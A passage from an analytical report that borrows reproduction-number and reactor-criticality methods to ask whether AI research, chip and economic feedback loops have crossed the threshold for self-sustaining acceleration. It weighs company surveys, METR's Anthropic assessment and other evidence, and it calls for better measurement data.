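For the example matrix, this gives 0.7 + 0.15/0.4 = 1.075. The direct effect is 0.7, and the other 0.375 comes back through group 2.

If group 2 is subcritical by itself, the type reproduction number is above 1 exactly when the spectral radius is. If group 2 sustains itself, its chains of infection never end, so the number has no finite value, and no action on group 1 alone can stop the disease.

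The method has a field application in rabies control in Tanzania, where vaccination campaigns reach dogs but not wildlife. *Potential for Rabies Control through Dog Vaccination in Wildlife-Abundant Communities of Tanzania* treats cats and all wild carnivores as a single second group. The number of dogs that need the vaccine depends on how many infections this group passes back to dogs, but not on which species in the group pass them.

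An AI company could use the same shortcut. It could treat chip research, factories and the rest of the economy as one group and measure how much further software progress a 1% improvement in software eventually causes through all routes. If everything outside software is subcritical, the company could tell from that one number whether the loops together cross the threshold, without estimating each link separately. But it would have to wait for the slow routes. A six-month trial would record the 0.7 that stays within software and miss the 0.375 that comes back after other people have designed, made and installed better chips, so the result would look safely subcritical.

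### How much one loop would have to weaken

Some measures weaken only a single link. Clean drinking water, for example, stops people catching cholera from a contaminated source but has no effect on direct transmission. Shuai, Heesterbeek and van den Driessche (2013), in *Extending the type reproduction number to infectious disease control*, cover such cases with a target reproduction number. Put the targeted entries of K into a matrix $K_S$ with zeros everywhere else. The number is then

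$$T_S = \rho\left(K_S\,(I-K+K_S)^{-1}\right).$$

The inverse adds up all chains that avoid the targeted links, and $K_S$ adds one step through a targeted link. (This is the version from a 2015 erratum, since the original definition failed for some sets of links.) Dividing every targeted entry by $T_S$ brings the system exactly to the threshold, so the required cut is $1 - 1/T_S$. For the example matrix, the numbers are:

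| Links that the measure weakens | Reproduction number | Cut needed |
|---|---|---|
| All four | 1.04 | 4% |
| Everything group 1 causes, or everything it catches | 1.075 | 7% |
| Everything group 2 causes, or everything it catches | 1.10 | 9% |
| Both cross-terms | 1.12 | 11% |
| Self-term of group 1 | 1.12 | 11% |
| Self-term of group 2 | 1.20 | 17% |
| One cross-term | 1.25 | 20% |

The 1.25 in the last row is the growth over a full circuit through both groups. All seven numbers describe the same system. Shuai and colleagues prove that adding links to the target always reduces the cut needed, and that all such numbers cross 1 together whenever they are defined.

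When every AI loop passes through the common pool of AI labour, the number for one loop is its strength divided by the difference between 1 and the combined strength of the others. In the example of four loops that add up to 1.007, the software loop has a strength of 0.4 and the others add up to 0.607. Its number is 1.017, so a cut of 1.7 percent in the software loop would bring the system to the threshold. If AI does all of software research and 5 percent of the work elsewhere, the strengths add up to 1.33 and the software loop has to be cut by about a third. If chip technology alone has a strength of 4, as in Forethought's estimate for full automation, the number for software doesn't exist, and even a complete ban on AI in software research would leave the system above the threshold.

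The cost of the cut depends on more than its size. *Individual and neighborhood based socioeconomic factors relevant for contact behaviour*, a study of social contacts and epidemics, multiplies each group's cut by the group's share of the population, because a large cut in a small group can affect fewer people than a small cut in a large one. Comparing AI loops would need a similar weight, such as the money a company loses for each percentage point of automation it gives up. Also, a cut to the threshold stops the acceleration but not the growth.

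### What steady growth rules out

Collatz's theorem applies to growth rates as well as numbers of cases, so historical growth records are informative. Suppose that every sector of the economy has grown at a constant percentage rate. In the growth model, the rates g satisfy $g = rn + Fg$, where rn is the growth that outside inputs such as human researchers contribute. If that contribution is zero or positive in every sector, Fg is no larger than g in any of them, and applying F again can never increase the result. Repeatedly applying a matrix with a spectral radius above 1 would eventually increase the growth rates, so the spectral radius of F is at most 1.

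A record that also shows how much outside inputs contributed gives narrower limits on the spectral radius, which lies between the smallest and largest share of any sector's growth that comes from the other sectors. In the earlier example with spillovers of 0.4, software grows 15 percent a year, including 1 point from outside research, and chips grow 35 percent, including 5 points from outside research. The shares from other sectors are 93 and 86 percent, and the spectral radius is 0.89. Epidemiologists use a similar calculation for diseases that can't sustain themselves. If 30 of every 100 cases arrive from abroad, earlier cases caused the other 70, and the multiplication factor is about 0.7.

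Conversely, if outside inputs are constant and the growth rate of every sector is rising, Fg is larger than g in every sector and the spectral radius is above 1. Both conditions are necessary. In the supercritical example with spillovers of 0.5, software growth slowed for almost five years while chip growth sped up, so data on only some sectors can be misleading. Growing outside inputs can also speed up a subcritical system. With spillovers of 0.4 and the same outside research as before, software growth rises from 5 percent a year and levels off at 15 percent, while chip growth rises from 12 percent and levels off at 35 percent.

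Inputs to AI development have grown rapidly, and Cunningham and colleagues note that outside investors, not revenue, finance most of AI companies' spending. Faster progress while investment is rising therefore doesn't show that the loops have crossed the threshold. The upper limit from steady growth is more robust, since it requires only that outside inputs did not hold growth back. It holds whether investors' money counts as an outside input or as part of the economic loop.

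But the limit applies to the links as they were when the data were produced. AI did little of the research behind most of the available data, and the links from AI to research have probably strengthened since. Cunningham and colleagues point out that the step from OpenAI's GPT-4 to GPT-5 raised researchers' productivity much more than the step from GPT-1 to GPT-2. The estimate of algorithmic progress they use dates from 2024, before coding agents were widely used.

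Growth also reacts slowly to a change in the links. Suppose the spillovers in the example rise overnight from 0.4 to 0.5, which lifts the spectral radius from 0.89 to 1.12. One year later, software is growing at about 15.5 percent instead of 15, and chips at about 35.5 percent instead of 35. No realistic measurement of technological progress would detect a change that small. A system could therefore have become supercritical last year and still show steady growth up to this year.

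### One record, several explanations

Steady growth limits the spectral radius but gives little information about the separate links. Cunningham and colleagues assume that algorithmic efficiency and research effort have both tripled every year, which is a continuous growth rate of about 110 percent. They divide one by the other and get returns to research of 1. Suppose that chip quality has meanwhile grown at a continuous rate of 37 percent, or about 45 percent from one year to the next, and that software responds to chip quality with a long-run spillover s. The record then requires

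$$110 = r \times 110 + s \times 37.$$

Both r = 1 with no spillover and r = 0.83 with a spillover of 0.5 satisfy this, and the three growth rates fit both equally well.

The choice affects whether a software takeoff is possible. If AI does all software research, r is the strength of the software loop, so the first reading puts software exactly at the threshold and the second puts it below. The second reading also makes software more dependent on chips. To see what this means for the two together, let c be the strength of the chip technology loop and keep the number of chips fixed. AI labour is then software quality times chip quality, and the matrix is

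$$\begin{pmatrix} r & r+s \\ c & c \end{pmatrix}.$$

The two-group rule gives a joint takeoff if $c > (1-r)/(1+s)$.

| Spillover from chips to software | Returns to software research | Chip loop strength needed for a joint takeoff |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.00 | Anything above 0 |
| 0.5 | 0.83 | 0.11 |
| 1 | 0.66 | 0.17 |
| 2 | 0.33 | 0.22 |

All four rows fit the record perfectly. They differ much more on software alone than on software and chips together, because a chip loop of 0.22 is weak. With returns of 5 for chip hardware, AI would need to do only 4.5 percent of hardware research to produce a loop of that size.

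A longer record doesn't help if growth has been steady, because ten years at constant rates give the same equation for each sector as one year. With three sectors there are three equations and nine unknowns, since each sector has its own returns to research and two incoming spillovers. To estimate these separately, researchers need periods in which one input changed and the others did not, such as a chip shortage in a year when hiring continued as normal.

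AI companies could create such a change on purpose. Cunningham and colleagues' clearest suggested test is to give teams random amounts of staff and computing power, though they acknowledge this would be expensive. Varying the amount of AI labour instead of human labour would cost less. The cheapest option is to ask research managers how much more their teams would achieve with twice the researchers, twice the computing power, or both. Their answers would be opinions and would cover only the links that run through a laboratory's own research budget.

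Because spillovers can't be negative, the steady record does limit r to at most 1 here and s to at most about 3. Each limit holds only if the analyst has measured the outside inputs correctly and software growth has had time to adjust to them. If research effort suddenly grew at 200 percent while software still grew at 110 percent, the division would give an r of 0.55, even though the true r had not changed. Cunningham and colleagues therefore trust the formula for the past but not for a period in which AI changes research quickly. Some of the measured growth in software quality may also come from more computing power, because some algorithms work better at larger scales.

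### Counting the same growth twice

Different specialists usually estimate different loops. One team might study software, credit all its growth to research effort and report an r of 1. Another might study computing, find that better chips supplied 18.5 of the 110 percentage points of software growth, and report a spillover of 0.5. Each team can defend its figure on the data it used. But putting both figures into one matrix implies that software should have grown by 110 + 18.5 = 128.5 percent, rather than the actual 110 percent.

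The error can change whether the test finds a joint takeoff. If the chip loop has a strength of 0.1, then with an r of 1 and a spillover of 0.5, the matrix above has a spectral radius of 1.14, which means a joint takeoff. With an r of 0.83 and the same spillover, which matches the record, the spectral radius is 0.98, which means no joint takeoff. The surplus 18.5 points account for the entire difference.

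Both figures can be right if the first team's measure of research effort already includes the better chips. Suppose that half of research spending goes on staff and half on computing. Staff grow at 110 percent, and so does computing power, with 73 points coming from additional chips and 37 from better ones. Research effort measured in staff and computing power then grows at 110 percent, and r is 1. Better chips contribute half of their 37 points, or 18.5, to the growth in research effort, so the 110 points already include the effect of the 0.5 spillover. Before combining two estimates, a modeller therefore has to know whether the research input counts chips or calculations. Many published estimates of research effort count neither and start from spending.

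Most of these errors can be caught by multiplying the estimated links by the historical growth rates and comparing the total for each sector with its actual growth. For chip hardware, returns to research of 5 account for all the historical growth in transistor density. If better design software supplied 10 of the 35 percentage points a year, the returns to research would be 3.7. A model that includes a spillover from software to chips but keeps the 5 fails the check because its total exceeds the actual growth.

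### The approach to critical

Nuclear engineers can estimate the threshold of a whole system while it is still below that threshold, without measuring its parts. They place a neutron source in an assembly with too little fuel to sustain a chain reaction. If the multiplication factor is k, each neutron from the source leads to 1/(1 − k) neutrons in total, so a detector counts twice as many neutrons when k is 0.5 as when there is no fuel, and ten times as many when k is 0.9. The count grows without limit as k approaches 1, so the engineers plot its inverse, 1 − k, which falls to zero at the threshold. They add fuel in steps, draw a line through the latest points and extend it to zero to estimate the critical amount of fuel. Enrico Fermi's group used this method in Chicago in 1942 to predict the layer of uranium and graphite at which the first reactor would become critical.

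In a system with several groups, the method measures the type reproduction number $T_1$ from earlier in this section. If the source feeds group 1 and the detector counts only members of group 1, each founder leads to $T_1$ new members of the group on average, and each of these does the same, so the total per founder is $1/(1-T_1)$. A detector in one group can find the joint threshold because $T_1$ includes chains that pass through other groups and return.

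The straight line can be misleading, however. If all four links in the two-group example start at zero and rise together towards their full values, the system becomes critical when they reach 96 percent of those values.

| Links as a share of their full values | Total members of group 1 per founder | Inverse | Threshold predicted from this and the previous row |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 1.00 | 1.00 | |
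| 50% | 1.68 | 0.60 | 124% |
| 80% | 3.92 | 0.26 | 102% |
| 90% | 9.45 | 0.11 | 97% |

The first two predictions suggest that the full system would be safe. The loop through both groups contains two links, so its strength grows with the square of their share. It contributes almost nothing at first, so the inverse falls slowly in the early steps and faster later. Engineers allow for such curves by adding only a fraction of the remaining fuel at each step, commonly half, and then making a new prediction.

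Growth economics has the same multiplier, with human workforce growth in place of the neutron source and automation in place of the fuel. In the calibration of Davidson and colleagues, if AI does a share f of the work in every sector, growth is (1 − f)/(1 − 7.53f) times as fast as without automation. Dividing the share of work that people still do, 1 − f, by this growth factor gives 1 − 7.53f, a straight line that reaches zero at 13.3 percent automation. The line is straight because each loop passes through the common pool of AI labour and depends on only one automation share. An observer who saw growth rise by a factor of 1.52 at 5 percent automation could therefore predict the 13.3 percent threshold exactly.

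Small errors in the growth factor lead to large ones in the prediction. If the observer measured 1.4 instead of 1.52, the predicted threshold would be 15.6 percent, and if they measured 1.65, it would be 11.8 percent. The measurement becomes more reliable nearer the threshold. Growth doubles about halfway to the threshold, much as a doubled neutron count means that a reactor assembly is about halfway to critical.

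Reactor engineers keep the neutron source constant and know how much fuel they have added, whereas spending on AI has grown quickly for reasons other than automation, and nobody has a direct measure of f. If bottlenecks weaken the links as AI labour grows, a line through early readings would also predict the threshold too soon.

The longest delay comes from the system's own slow adjustment. Neutron counts settle within minutes after each addition of fuel, although they take longer near the threshold. In the subcritical growth example, with a spectral radius of 0.89, a deviation from balanced growth shrinks by only about 1 percent a year, so it takes about 70 years to halve. Automation would increase long before growth reached the level the formula gives for the current degree of automation, so measurements taken in the meantime would understate the multiplier and make the threshold seem farther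 away than it is.

Observers could instead measure how quickly growth rates change right after an increase in automation. In the growth model, an extra percentage point of automation immediately shifts the rate at which a sector accelerates, by an amount that depends on the sector's research exponent η and the growth of AI labour. But calculating the loop's strength from that shift also requires the sector's diminishing returns β, and observers can estimate only the ratio of η to β from a record of steady growth.

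## Estimates of the loops and the links between them

Cunningham and colleagues have put numbers into their condition for the software loop. Two of them, writing for METR, call the calibration very loose and a first draft. It also leaves out the economic loops, but it has only three factors, so readers can see which ones the answer depends on.

### The core loop, step by step

The calibration measures capability with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model, which combines many benchmarks. With research effort R as the step between capability C and algorithms A, the condition for self-sustaining acceleration is

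$$r \times \varepsilon_{R,C} \times \varepsilon_{C,A} > 1.$$

The returns to research, r, are about 1, the value that steady past growth implies.

The last factor is how much capability responds to better algorithms. Cunningham and colleagues assume that doubling the efficiency of algorithms raises capability as much as doubling the training compute. In Epoch AI's data, the ECI score rises by about 6.5 points for each unit of the natural logarithm of training compute, or about 15 points for ten times the compute. Cunningham and colleagues treat one ECI point as one unit of log capability. As with the feedback matrix, the choice of scale does not affect the result.

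The product exceeds 1 if $\varepsilon_{R,C}$ is above 1/6.5, or about 0.15, so one more ECI point has to raise research effort by about 15 percent. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.8 scores one point more than Opus 4.7. To meet this condition, switching models would have had to make Anthropic's research about 15 percent more productive.

Cunningham and colleagues infer the productivity gain per point because they have almost no direct evidence on it. Opus 4.8 scores 16 points more than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which came out in February 2025, when studies had not established that AI made engineers faster. In a 2026 survey, Anthropic's staff said that AI made them about four times as productive. A fourfold gain over 16 points is ln 4/16 = 0.087, or about 9 percent per point, which makes the strength of the core loop 0.087 × 6.5, or 0.56. Cunningham and colleagues think the fourfold figure is very likely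 too high, which would put the loop even further below the threshold of 1. Reaching the threshold would have required an almost twelvefold gain over the same 16 points.

The 9 percent is an average over more than a year, but whether the loop has reached the threshold depends on the effect of the next point. If the whole fourfold gain from AI came within the last nine points, the loop would already be at 1. Cunningham and colleagues agree that the response has probably been rising, and they don't rule out an acceleration in the near future.

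The returns to research are also uncertain. Cunningham and colleagues list estimates of algorithmic progress that range from 1.5-fold to tenfold a year. The table varies only this estimate and keeps their other numbers. As a check, the last column shows how fast ECI should have risen if training compute grew 4.5-fold a year, the middle of the range they cite.

| Algorithmic progress per year | Returns to research | Gain in research effort needed per ECI point | Core loop at 9% per point | Implied ECI points per year |
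|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.5-fold (small models) | 0.37 | 42% | 0.21 | 12 |
| 2.5-fold (largest models) | 0.83 | 18% | 0.47 | 16 |
| 3-fold (used in the calibration) | 1.00 | 15% | 0.56 | 17 |
| 3.5-fold (including post-training) | 1.14 | 13% | 0.64 | 18 |
| 10-fold (including post-training) | 2.10 | 7% | 1.18 | 25 |

With tenfold progress, the core loop would already be above the threshold. But Epoch AI finds that the best ECI score has risen by only about 14 points a year since late 2024, and OpenAI, using its own version of the index, finds a rise of 16.4 points a year since August 2025, according to the Russian news report *ИИ-агенты OpenAI уже самостоятельно выполняют 46% коротких исследовательских задач* (2026). Tenfold progress fits these rates only if training compute has hardly grown, or if an ECI point takes much more effective compute than the figure of 6.5 implies. The four smaller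 estimates fit about equally well.

### How much AI raises research effort

Most of the evidence on the middle factor comes from the companies themselves. The fourfold figure is the median answer in a March 2026 poll of 130 research staff, according to Anthropic's *When AI builds itself* (2026). The staff compared their output using Mythos Preview, then Anthropic's strongest model, with their likely output without AI. Anthropic expects that the true gain was somewhat lower. Cunningham and colleagues also cite a METR survey of technical workers, whose answers ranged from 1.4-fold to twofold. A twofold gain over the 16 points would make the core loop 0.28.

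Outsiders have reasons to distrust such surveys. In May 2026, METR (2026) reviewed an earlier Anthropic risk report and found that the report's staff survey provided little evidence, because of the small sample, the coarse questions and the way Anthropic framed them. METR's own research had also shown that people are bad at judging how AI affects their work.

Anthropic's other self-reported figures measure activity rather than progress. Claude wrote more than 80 percent of the code that the company merged in May 2026, and a typical engineer merged eight times as much code a day in the second quarter of 2026 as in 2024. Anthropic warns that the eightfold figure almost certainly overstates the gain in productivity. Thomas Kwa of METR reasons that if engineers could not use more code without doing more of their other work, faster coding could at most double the code output of those who used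 to spend half their time coding. An eightfold rise therefore means either that engineers can use much more code without doing more of their other work, or that much of the new code is worth less than the old. Anthropic has found that human review of code is now a bottleneck.

In September 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude "leads" 26 percent of its AI research and development, up from under 1 percent in February (Campbell, 2026, *Anthropic says Claude 'leads' 26 percent of its AI R&D work*). If this were the automation share f of the hub model, the software loop would have a strength of about 0.26. But Anthropic used its own models to rate who led the work. Also, f measures how strongly research responds to more AI labour, which can be high for work that people lead and low for work that AI leads.

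OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026), a November update, gives figures on autonomous work, which are also self-reported. Agents completed an estimated 46 percent of research tasks that would take a person two to four hours, up from 23 percent in March. For tasks of four to eight hours, the rate rose from 13 to 35 percent. OpenAI cautions that the results vary greatly with the kind of work.

OpenAI also asked 101 research staff what they would give up to keep the best coding agents for three months. The median answers were 40 percent of their team's headcount or, in a separate question, 30 percent of its computing power. These answers give a rough estimate of the agents' effect if we assume that a team's output depends on headcount with exponent a and on computing power with exponent 1 − a. If either loss is as bad as losing the agents, then $0.6^{a} = 0.7^{1-a}$, and a is about 0.41. Losing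 40 percent of the staff would then cut output by 19 percent, so the agents make the team about 23 percent more productive.

A gain of 23 percent is far below fourfold, and spread over 16 ECI points it would give a core loop of only 0.09. The answers may understate the gain if staff assumed they could fall back on older agents, and also because a team can manage without colleagues more easily for three months than for a year. Even so, the gap between 0.09 and 0.56 comes from asking people in the same kind of job two different questions.

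#### A second route through spending

Cunningham and colleagues suggest another way to estimate the middle factor. AI researchers run on inference compute, the computing power used to run finished models. If a company spends its research budget well, research effort responds to each input in proportion to that input's share of the spending. Cunningham and colleagues treat AI labour as the number of AI researchers times their quality, which rises with ECI. They infer from older work on training and inference that one more ECI point has the same effect as 15 to 30 percent more AI researchers.

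Multiplying by 6.5 gives a core loop of 0.98 to 1.95 times the share of research spending that goes to inference. At the upper figure, the loop reaches the threshold when inference takes about half of the budget, but at the lower figure it would fall just short even if inference took all of it. If inference took a quarter of the budget, the loop would be between 0.24 and 0.49.

No company publishes this share, and Cunningham and colleagues assume it is still low. It is rising quickly at OpenAI, where the median researcher used $2,400 worth of agents a day in October 2026, 62 percent more than in September. A researcher at the 90th percentile used $23,000 worth a day. At 230 working days a year, the median comes to about $550,000 annually. These figures use list prices for outside customers, which may differ a lot from OpenAI's costs.

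#### METR's investigation at Anthropic

The most direct evidence is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), published on 5 November after an 11-week investigation. METR saw internal benchmark scores, training data and staff surveys, and conducted about 15 interviews. The Indian Express' *How is Anthropic using AI to speed up its own development?* (2026) reports that the benchmark scores of Anthropic's models have risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as they did before (95 percent confidence interval 1.5 to 2.8). METR is confident that faster growth in training compute did not cause the acceleration. It attributes most of the current acceleration to AI, but thinks other causes probably played a large role in late 2025.

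Much of METR's case is not public, because Anthropic could redact any confidential information and removed most of the evidence that METR found most informative. The blogger Zvi Mowshowitz, who quotes the report at length in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026), points out that the acceleration is much harder to see in public models, because the measured rate depends on internal models that Anthropic has not released.

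If a core loop of strength ℓ is added to steadily growing outside inputs, capability eventually grows 1/(1 − ℓ) times as fast. By this calibration, the factor of 1.9 corresponds to a loop strength of 0.47, and its confidence interval to strengths between 0.33 and 0.64. The 0.56 from the staff survey falls inside that range.

The agreement is weaker than it looks. Growth adjusts slowly to a stronger loop, so the true strength could be higher than 0.47, and a loop whose strength had recently passed 1 would also produce a factor of 1.9 while growth was still accelerating. If the acceleration had other causes too, the strength would be lower. For OpenAI, the same calculation gives 0.15 if one treats its 16.4 points a year as an acceleration from Epoch AI's 14, but two versions of an index may differ by that much for other reasons.

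Anthropic's staff also told METR that the company's best internal model made them about 12 times as productive, twice what they had reported a few months earlier for Mythos 5. The loop would be at the threshold if research effort doubled by the time models gained 4.5 ECI points, which takes about two months at twice the usual pace. If the doubling took three or four months, the loop's strength would be 0.5 to 0.6. But the productivity figures come from informal polls, and they are hard to reconcile with overall progress that is only about twice as fast. Either staff overestimate the gain, or something else that AI does not speed up prevents most of the time saved from speeding up progress.

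### Adding the economic loops

Cunningham and colleagues leave for future work an estimate that includes the economic loops. The following calculation applies their three-channel formula to the numbers already available, as an illustration rather than an estimate.

The second channel runs from capability through output to training compute. If output is an AI company's revenue, and revenue triples each year while ECI rises by 15 points, the elasticity of revenue with respect to capability is ln 3/15 = 0.073 per point. Multiplying this by the 6.5 points that each unit of log compute adds gives a loop strength of 0.48. The formula also contains a loop through data, which is set to zero here because no estimates of its strength exist.

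If output means GDP, the strength of the same loop is close to zero. Cunningham and colleagues cite a survey of more than 5,000 executives, in which nine in ten had seen no effect of AI on their firm's productivity or employment over the previous three years. On average, the executives expected AI to raise output by 0.8 percent over the next three years. If ECI rises by 45 points in that time, the loop has a strength of about 0.001.

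The third channel runs from output through the computing power that research uses. With returns to research of 1, its strength is 0.48 × s, where s is the share of research effort that comes from computing power. Companies don't publish s, so the table doesn't assign it a value.

| Gain in research effort over 16 points | Meaning of output | Core loop | Training compute | Research compute | Total |
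|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fourfold | Revenue of an AI company | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.48 s | 1.04 + 0.48 s |
| Twofold | Revenue of an AI company | 0.28 | 0.48 | 0.48 s | 0.76 + 0.48 s |
| Fourfold | GDP | 0.56 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.56 |
| Twofold | GDP | 0.28 | about 0 | about 0 | 0.28 |

The total ranges from 0.28 to 1.52 and depends most on how output is defined. In the second row, the total exceeds 1 if computing power accounts for more than about half of research effort.

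The share s also affects the core loop. Staff who say that AI makes them four times as productive are describing their own work, but research also depends on computing power. If s is two thirds, a fourfold gain in staff productivity raises research effort by only about 59 percent, and the core loop falls from 0.56 to 0.19. The economic loop almost makes up for this drop, since the third channel then contributes 0.32. The total is 0.98, compared with 1.04 when s is zero.

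None of these totals should be read as evidence of a takeoff, partly because revenue also grows for reasons other than better models. Companies adopt models that have existed for a year, developers build products around them, and one AI company takes customers from another. Todd (2026), in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?*, finds that the combined revenue of the leading companies, excluding Google's Gemini, grew 3.2-fold in 2024, 4.7-fold in 2025 and at an annual rate of eightfold in early 2026. The same formula gives loop strengths of 0.50, 0.67 and 0.90 for these rates. Most of the increase comes from Anthropic, whose revenue has grown about tenfold a year and now makes up a larger part of the total. The ECI frontier did not speed up nearly as much, so faster capability growth alone cannot explain the rise in revenue growth.

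The other reason is that the illustration uses the same growth record twice. ECI rose by about 15 points a year. A core loop of 0.56 accounts for 8.4 of them, and a training-compute loop of 0.48 for another 7.1. Together they account for slightly more than the whole increase, which leaves none to attribute to investors' billions or to hiring at AI companies. But those companies' headcount grew two- to threefold a year, and investors finance most of their spending. At least one of the loops must therefore have been weaker than its value in the table during the period the data cover.

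### Kernels, chips and factories

Any help AI gives to chip research would add to these totals. The evidence on kernels, chips and factories consists mostly of single achievements rather than elasticities.

The closest link to the software loop is the optimisation of kernels, the small programs that carry out basic operations on a chip. Google DeepMind reported in May 2025 that AlphaEvolve, an agent that proposes and tests changes to code, had sped up one kernel used in training its Gemini models by 23 percent. This cut total training time by only 1 percent, because the kernel accounted for about a twentieth of it. On the calibration's numbers, a 1 percent cut corresponds to about 0.07 ECI points, while algorithmic progress from all sources adds about 7 points a year.

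AI has since become much better at this kind of work. Anthropic gives each new model the code that trains a small AI model and asks it to make the code faster. Claude Opus 4 achieved about a threefold speed-up in May 2025, and Mythos Preview about 52-fold in April 2026. A skilled person needs four to eight hours for a fourfold speed-up. Anthropic warns against treating the 52-fold figure as a gain in real training, because the result depends on how much the starting code can be improved.

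Results at OpenAI suggest that such tests differ from daily work. Agents there succeeded in 79 percent of tasks that involved monitoring training runs, but in only 25 percent of those that involved writing code to run models for users. Cunningham and colleagues, however, expected AI to help most with making models run faster.

Faster inference matters for the matrix because it gives a company more AI researchers on the same chips. In an appendix, Cunningham and colleagues treat inference as a separate sector with two loops. One stays inside the sector. In the other, greater capability improves inference, which helps training research raise capability further. This second loop adds to the core loop, so it could push a subcritical system over the threshold. They think it is currently weak, because the gains from METR's agents on the NanoGPT task levelled off early.

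The best-known case in chip design is AlphaChip, a Google system that learns to place a chip's components. *A graph placement methodology for fast chip design* (Mirhoseini, Goldie and colleagues, 2021) introduced the method, and Google has used it for parts of several generations of its own AI chips. Google says AlphaChip's layouts need a few percent less wiring than its human experts' layouts. In *Assessment of Reinforcement Learning for Macro Placement*, Cheng, Kahng and colleagues (2023) tried to reproduce the method and found that older techniques often did as well or better. Google's researchers replied that the test had skipped training on earlier chips, which the method relies on.

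Even if Google is right, a few percent less wiring doesn't show how much more computation a chip does, and placement is one step among many. The matrix test requires an estimate of the share of chip research that responds to better AI. With returns of 5 for chip hardware, as Davidson and colleagues assume in their calibration, each percentage point of that share adds 0.05 to the sum of loop strengths. A share of 5 percent would be enough to close the gap in the second row of the table, even with s at zero, so the difference between 1 percent and 10 percent matters a great deal.

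The OpenAI survey offers a little new evidence on the link in the other direction, from chips to software. The exponents that make its two median answers consistent are 0.41 for staff and 0.59 for computing power, so 1 percent more computing power would be worth more to a team than 1 percent more people. Whitfill and Wu's regressions did not settle how well one can replace the other. METR saw no sign at Anthropic that a shortage of computing power for training or experiments would hold back progress in the next 12 months. However, METR's understanding of the bottlenecks changed several times as more data came in, and Anthropic redacted the analysis.

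It is easier to see that revenue increases computing power than to measure by how much. Cunningham and colleagues use an Epoch AI figure that puts growth in the world's AI computing capacity at about 3.3-fold a year. Because revenue covers only part of AI companies' spending, they suggest defining output more broadly, as the budget a company can raise from all sources. The link then measures how much more money a better model brings in, whether from customers or from investors.

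Evidence for the chip production loop is the weakest. The machines that move and process silicon wafers in chip factories don't count towards the automation share, because they don't get better when a language model does. Anthropic expects that advances in robotics might soon follow AI systems that can improve themselves, but it also names the pace of chip production and power grid expansion as possible limits. For now, the case for this loop's strength depends on Forethought's argument that robots could build more robots.

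### Data that would narrow the range

Cunningham and colleagues name three large unknowns: the growth of algorithmic efficiency inside AI companies; the division of research spending among people, data, experiments and inference; and the share of technical advances that come from AI. The table shows how much the calculations above change with each uncertain number.

| Unknown | Effect on the loops | Data that would help |
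|---|---|---|
| Algorithmic progress | Core loop between 0.21 and 1.18 | Training compute of models released since 2024, and efficiency measured at several scales |
| Gain in research effort | Core loop between 0.09 and 0.56 | Randomised trials that compare staff with a newer and an older model |
| Share of research spending on inference | Core loop between 0 and 1.95 | Spending on inference by research area and over time |
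| Response of budgets to capability | Training-compute loop between 0 and 0.90 | Revenue and financing costs before and after new models |

Companies already know much of this. They could publish their yearly research spending along with their own price index, which outsiders can't construct because computing gets cheaper while wages rise. The trials would have to vary the AI model. Most existing studies compare people who use AI with people who don't, which measures the total gain from AI, not the gain from one more ECI point.

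*Measuring AI R&D Automation* (Chan, Padarath and colleagues, 2026) proposes 14 metrics, several of which match these requests. A company would report how it divides its computing power, what share of its research spending goes to computing, how many researchers it employs and how much less computing power it needs each year to reach a given level of performance. Chan and colleagues consider the first three relatively straightforward to track. They suggest that governments collect the sensitive figures confidentially and perhaps publish industry totals. They also suggest that outside groups begin by estimating headcount and computing power from public sources. Trials that compare people, AI and teams of both take much more effort, because they need skilled participants and matching sets of tasks.

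AI companies have begun to report some relevant data. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* (2026) covers the share of research that AI leads, the oversight of AI agents and the allocation of computing power. Anthropic also plans to let outside evaluators monitor these figures from inside the company. OpenAI wants governments to require AI companies to track and publish signs that AI is speeding up its own development.

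Both lists of requests concentrate on AI companies. Meeting them would improve the estimates for the software loop and for the links between software, revenue and computing power, but not for chip research or chip factories. Cunningham and colleagues plan to extend their model to hardware research. To fill in the entry for hardware research, a chip designer could run the trial they want from AI companies, giving some teams a newer model than others and comparing how much each team improves its part of a chip.
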